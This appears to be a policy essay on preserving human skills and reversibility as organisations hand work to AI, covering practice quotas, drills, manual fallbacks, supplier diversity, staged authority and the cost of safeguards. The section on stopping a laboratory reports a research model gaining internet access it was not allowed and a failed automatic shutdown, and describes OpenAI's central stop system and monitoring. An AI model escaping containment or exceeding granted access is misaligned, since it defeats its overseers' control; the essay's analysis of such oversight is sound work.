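Park and colleagues emphasise the 20 per cent rule, which amounts to one day a week without AI, because it leaves people with 92 per cent more capability than they would have without a rule. But without a rule, they would have very little capability. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and lose more than half of it even under the 20 per cent rule. Only the 40 per cent rule keeps them above 0.5, which the paper treats as the threshold for resilience.

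An employer can't use the two models to decide how much practice is enough, because they measure skill on different scales and neither has a well-measured forgetting rate. A better approach is to test staff without the machine and give them more practice if their results fall.

An employer that has its staff practise working without a tool also gives up some output, and it gives up more as the tool improves. If a tool makes people m times as productive and they spend a fraction f of their time without it, their output is lower by a fraction f(1 − 1/m) than if they used it all the time. Working one day in five without the tool reduces output by 4 per cent if the tool makes people a quarter more productive, 10 per cent if it doubles their productivity and 18 per cent if it multiplies it by ten.

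Airlines already do some of this. In safety alerts issued in 2013 and 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path gives similar advice. The alerts are only recommendations, though Park and colleagues cite them as a precedent for mandatory practice. Since March 2019, however, a binding FAA rule has required US airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly departures and arrivals by hand.

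The 2013 alert suggests practising outside the band of altitudes where aircraft normally need an autopilot to hold their height precisely. Park and colleagues also describe the advice as applying to cruise, the long level part of a flight, but most airliners cruise within that band. Pilots therefore get most of their practice while climbing and descending. Flying by hand with the map display on also does little to exercise the mental skills that the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues struggled with most.

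An employer could make delegation less attractive instead of setting a quota, for example by giving more credit for unaided work. Huang and Vishnoi represent this by adding a penalty for each delegated task. In the earlier example, Ben delegated 30 per cent of his tasks, above the boundary of about 24 per cent. With a penalty of 0.11 per delegated task, an AI of skill 0.5 would have been only as attractive to him as one of skill 0.4. The boundary would then have been 43 per cent, and he would have kept learning. Protecting him equally well from an AI of skill 0.8 would require a penalty of 0.32.

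Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who cut their reliance twice as fast when the AI does worse than they do. This enlarges the safe region, but only for people who are already better than the AI. Someone like Ben never sees the AI do worse, so the habit doesn't help him. These are mathematical results, and nobody has tested either measure on real workers over several years.

### Drills and manual fallback

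In other simulations, Park and colleagues made the AI unavailable at random. The simulated people's capability ended at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. They conclude that people are most vulnerable in the long run when an AI is perfectly reliable. But the simulated people lost only the use of a tool during a failure, while a hospital whose software failed one day in four would harm its patients. A planned drill gives staff the same practice at working without the software, and it can be held when extra help is available.

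Drills can also reveal problems that tests of individual skill would miss, which is partly why Winner proposed deliberately disconnecting technologies. Staff may all know how to dose water by hand and still discover that a valve has rusted shut or that the reference table exists only on the computer they have just switched off. For more than a decade, Netflix has used a program that randomly shuts down its servers during working hours, so that its engineers have to build services that survive such failures. This tests whether the software can recover, but not whether people could manage without it.

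The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires most banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their service continuity plans at least once a year.

A manual fallback needs equipment that can be operated by hand, as well as trained people. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The automated controls took much longer to repair. If the switches had responded only to the software, the crews could have done little.

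The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro had a similar experience in March 2019, when criminals locked its computers and demanded a ransom. Staff ran many of its plants by hand using printed orders, and some retired workers came back to help. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars. In another twenty years, the company may have no retired workers who ever ran the plants by hand.

European law has stricter rules on stopping an automated system than on keeping a service running without it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can overrule them and stop them in a safe state. These systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign people with the necessary competence and authority to supervise them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026,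 but the EU has moved to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as water supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts.

A water company could comply with the oversight rules by giving a trained supervisor a stop button, even if no one could treat the water once the system had stopped.

### More than one supplier

A customer with several suppliers can leave one without giving up the service. The customer can also move work gradually to a new supplier and go back if it is worse. But this protection depends on the suppliers failing for different reasons. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three rely on the same data centre, and it has a 1 per cent chance of failing that year, the chance of losing all three is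 at least one in 100, or at least 80 times as high.

Spare capacity is expensive. When two suppliers share the work equally, each needs enough capacity to double its output if the other fails. With three suppliers, each needs enough to increase its output by half if one fails. The customer also pays to connect its systems to all of them and may lose a bulk discount.

DORA requires financial firms to have a tested exit plan for each technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and set out how to move the data and the service. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the EU's financial sector, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A single bank could probably move from one of these suppliers to another, but if one failed outright, hundreds of firms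 would try to move in the same week, and the others might not have enough capacity.

Such a plan also usually replaces one automated system with another. It protects a bank against problems with its supplier but doesn't preserve the skills of the clerks who once did the work.

### Authority in stages

An organisation can give a system a little authority at first and extend it only after checking the results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a new model into three stages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the document, OpenAI first trains and tests the model in an isolated environment. Staff then use it in their ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public. Before moving the model to the next stage, the company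 reviews the model and its safeguards.

The reviews can stop a model before its release. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI could delay the release partly because no customers depended on the model yet.

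OpenAI now thinks that developers should also have to document their safety measures before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

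It might be best to withhold some kinds of authority from AI systems at every stage of a handover. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, name three. AI systems should not make decisions that would be very hard to reverse, such as shutting down critical infrastructure. They should not directly control critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters. And they should not expand their own permissions or abilities without outside approval. People could enforce these limits without proving that the AI is always right.

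Shu and Wei also explain why a low error rate is not enough. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If each decision had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss in a billion decisions would be about 63 per cent.

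Shu and Wei present a theorem that their limits keep people in charge, but they assume most of the conclusion. They argue that the limits cap the AI's control, without showing that this cap is lower than the control people have.

The limits also don't prevent the gradual loss of people who can run a system manually. A water company could have humans make every irreversible decision and still lose its last manual operator, because no single retirement is an irreversible decision about the plant. To prevent this, the company would have to check both the software's performance and what its staff can still do each time it gives the software more authority.

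### Stopping a laboratory and stopping a service

OpenAI has also had to stop models it was still developing. On 20 September 2026, one of its research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed, and it took another two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

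OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the company's second pause in less than three months. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break its own defences. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

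OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and can stop their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It cuts off the models centrally, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay exists because the computers store each permission to run for a short time instead of checking it continuously. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

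A single control that stops every research job is an improvement on finding and ending each one separately. It would not have removed the whole delay in September, though, because the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop a job.

OpenAI could use this control freely because no hospital or water company was relying on its research jobs. The pause delayed the company's research, but that work could wait. If thousands of hospitals used a model to manage their wards, OpenAI could still cut it off in 35 seconds, but the hospitals might need days to rearrange their work. Stopping the model faster would give them less warning and would not help them pass the buffer test.

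The safe response to a failure may also differ between an experiment and a working system. If Control Room itself breaks down, it stops the models' output. That is sensible for an experiment, but a water plant that shut down whenever it lost contact with its supervisor would leave the town without water. The plant needs to switch to a simpler program or to human operators, and someone has to keep that backup ready. Stock exchanges can use automatic halts because most trades can wait a few minutes.

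The pause therefore shows that a company can stop its own work when it is worried, and start again, but it is weak evidence that a society could withdraw a system it uses every day.

### Can anyone afford it?

The main objection to all these measures is that they cost money every year, and competitors who skip them will gain ground. The reversible version in the worked example gives up a fifth of the benefit, and some real safeguards are about as expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20 per cent to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

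The pressure is worse when a company would not have to pay for all the harm it caused. The town in the example bears the whole loss of 100, so it prefers the reversible version once the chance of harm exceeds about 4 per cent. A company that would go bankrupt after losing 30 expects 20 − 40q from full handover, so it prefers the reversible version only if that chance exceeds 12.5 per cent. A company that would pay nothing prefers full handover however likely the harm is. Legislators could reduce this gap by making companies liable and requiring them to insure against the loss.

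They could also require every competitor to take the same precautions. If the law requires all US airlines to provide simulator training, none loses business to a rival that skips it, though passengers still pay for the training in their fares. Such rules can also cover foreign companies. The AI Act, for example, applies to systems sold in the EU wherever the developer is based.

Competition is least likely to eliminate manual fallbacks in the services people can least do without. A town's water company has no foreign rival that could win its customers by dismissing manual operators, and the same is largely true of power grids and air traffic control. Managers may still want to save money, but voters and regulators can decide to pay for a fallback without worrying that the business will go abroad.

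AI companies are in a harder position because they compete worldwide. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing the release of some models but neither was stopping. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but a company that did not want to fall behind would have had a reason to say the same.

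OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, and it wants developers to agree on limits that none may pass without showing adequate safeguards (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal does not yet specify the limits or how a company would prove that its safeguards are adequate.

Such an agreement could also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and TechSpot reports that calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Governments could avoid this problem by imposing the limits themselves or by exempting safety agreements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change companies' incentives and make developers' activities easier to monitor and coordinate, alongside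 agreements among the companies. Governments would need independent inspectors to do this, because a company would gain most from secretly breaking an agreement while its rivals kept to it.
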